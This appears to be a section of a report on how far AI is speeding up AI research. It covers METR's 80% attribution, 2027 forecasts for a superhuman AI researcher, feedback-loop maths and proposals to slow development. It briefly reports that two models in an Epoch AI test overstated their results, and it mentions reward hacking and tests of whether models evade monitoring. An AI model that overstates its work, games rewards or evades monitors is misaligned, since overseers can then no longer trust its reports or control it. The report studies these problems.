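### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR attributed roughly 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It reached this figure partly by elimination. METR doubted that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could explain why the acceleration had lasted a year, though they might have started it. Progress also sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help, which fits METR's explanation. By August 2026, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks from start to finish, with people supervising.

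Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could show other developers how to go faster.

The public evidence about productivity is weak. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the figure came from informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates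 the productivity gain. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents must have at least doubled a researcher's output if code quality had not changed, though others at METR disagree.

Even a true 12-fold gain in productivity would not make progress 12 times as fast, because researchers also need computation for experiments. If the pace rises with the square root of labour, for example, a 12-fold gain would make progress about 3.5 times as fast.

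OpenAI's Pachocki, by contrast, attributes the steep improvement in the company's basic models in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. The two companies may differ, and basic models are only part of what METR studied. But OpenAI's experience shows that a company's progress can speed up sharply mainly for reasons other than automation.

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and computation for training and experiments. It found none likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind several times during the investigation. METR said its estimate of the speed-up might be too high because, among other reasons, the index focuses on checkable tasks and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low, since automating more research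 would speed up progress further.

### From METR's estimate to a forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This matches the factor of 2^0.8 that results if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. By their estimate, this speedup put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

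They then forecast when companies would have a "superhuman AI researcher". They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They used several methods:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
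| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple feedback model | Some time in 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All of them now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

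The methods are less independent than they seem, because most rely on about a year of data from the same company. The full model is especially sensitive to METR's estimate. Even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November below 4%, so filtering keeps only the rare futures in which AI improves research fastest. If Ord's figure of 1.4 is right and AI still accounts for 80% of it, the AI-driven speed-up is only 1.3. That is the top of the range Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, and it would give little reason to move the forecast to 2027.

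The forecast also assumes that AI will soon be good at deciding which ideas are worth trying. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested a related ability in October 2026. Two models had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

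This doesn't contradict METR, because Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. A model that runs experiments quickly can speed up research without having good ideas. But replacing the researchers would require an ability that Epoch AI found models lacked. One test of one method can't show how long that will take. Pachocki thinks a sudden change is possible as soon as 2027, because OpenAI's models went quickly from attempting open problems in mathematics to solving important ones.

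### Can the feedback loop sustain itself?

AI can speed up research without causing runaway growth. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop in which AI helps improve AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam argues that returns to research diminish sharply, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources.

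A simplified version of the equation for new ideas shows what the strength of the loop means. Suppose research effort grows partly through hiring and spending, and partly because better AI does more of the work. The steady rate of progress is then

g = g₀ / (1 − L)

where g₀ is the rate without AI's help and L is the strength of the loop. An L of 0.2 means that each gain in AI causes a further gain a fifth as large, which causes another a fifth of that, and so on.

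| Strength of the loop, L | Progress compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times as fast |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | No steady rate; progress keeps speeding up |

On this scale, Naam's estimate puts L between 0.1 and 0.2, and the AI Futures Project's 1.7-fold speed-up would put it at about 0.4. Both are well below 1, so the loop can't yet sustain itself on either estimate. Naam also argued in September, before METR's report, that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's findings weaken that claim.

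The dispute is about whether L will stay at its current value. If people must still do some essential part of the research, that part will limit the pace however fast the rest becomes. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over that part too, which would raise L. Naam extrapolates from returns measured while humans did most of the research, but concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

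Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the speed at which people and organisations change will set the pace of AI's effects. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so they are not predicting a plateau in metrics such as the time horizon. Their argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and factories, which take years to change how they work. It depends on slow organisations remaining necessary, which is less clear for AI research because AI companies adopt their own tools very quickly.

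At OpenAI, for example, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at list prices. OpenAI reports that this was 62% more than in September. At that monthly rate, use would grow more than 300-fold in a year, which no budget could support for long. Some of the current speed-up may therefore come from growth in the use of coding agents that must soon slow.

### Slowing down on purpose

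Developers could also choose to flatten the trend. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested perplexity as the measure, following Pachocki's article of eight days earlier. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to emerge at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

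Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. The main one is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. A Chinese report, *Anthropic Responds to OpenAI's "AI Speed Limit" Proposal*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

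| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could game the metric, and that the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach models to maximise their scores. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including tests of trained models' abilities, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the companies.

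Pachocki had also acknowledged that loss has a floor above zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and that nobody knows where the floor is. Near it, loss would level off even if the models' abilities kept growing quickly. Comparing losses between companies is also difficult, because they use different tests and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's data with the same tokens, and got a loss of 0.819.

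Anthropic has already taken some steps alone. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, it postponed training its next base model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a single six-week delay would leave it about 25% lower at every later date than it would otherwise have been, but wouldn't change its growth rate. A wait for every new model would lower the growth rate. Anthropic finished training its three internal models roughly six weeks apart. If each new model depended entirely on help from the last, a 14-day wait each time would cut the growth rate by a quarter, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would cut it by 60–70%. The real effect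 would be much smaller, because researchers can keep working with older models in the meantime.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had really slowed down. As Tech Trenches notes, Anthropic is the only source for both the original training date and the new one. Public metrics would not resolve the question, because they track released models. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, which delayed the model's effect on public trends but did not stop the company from using it.
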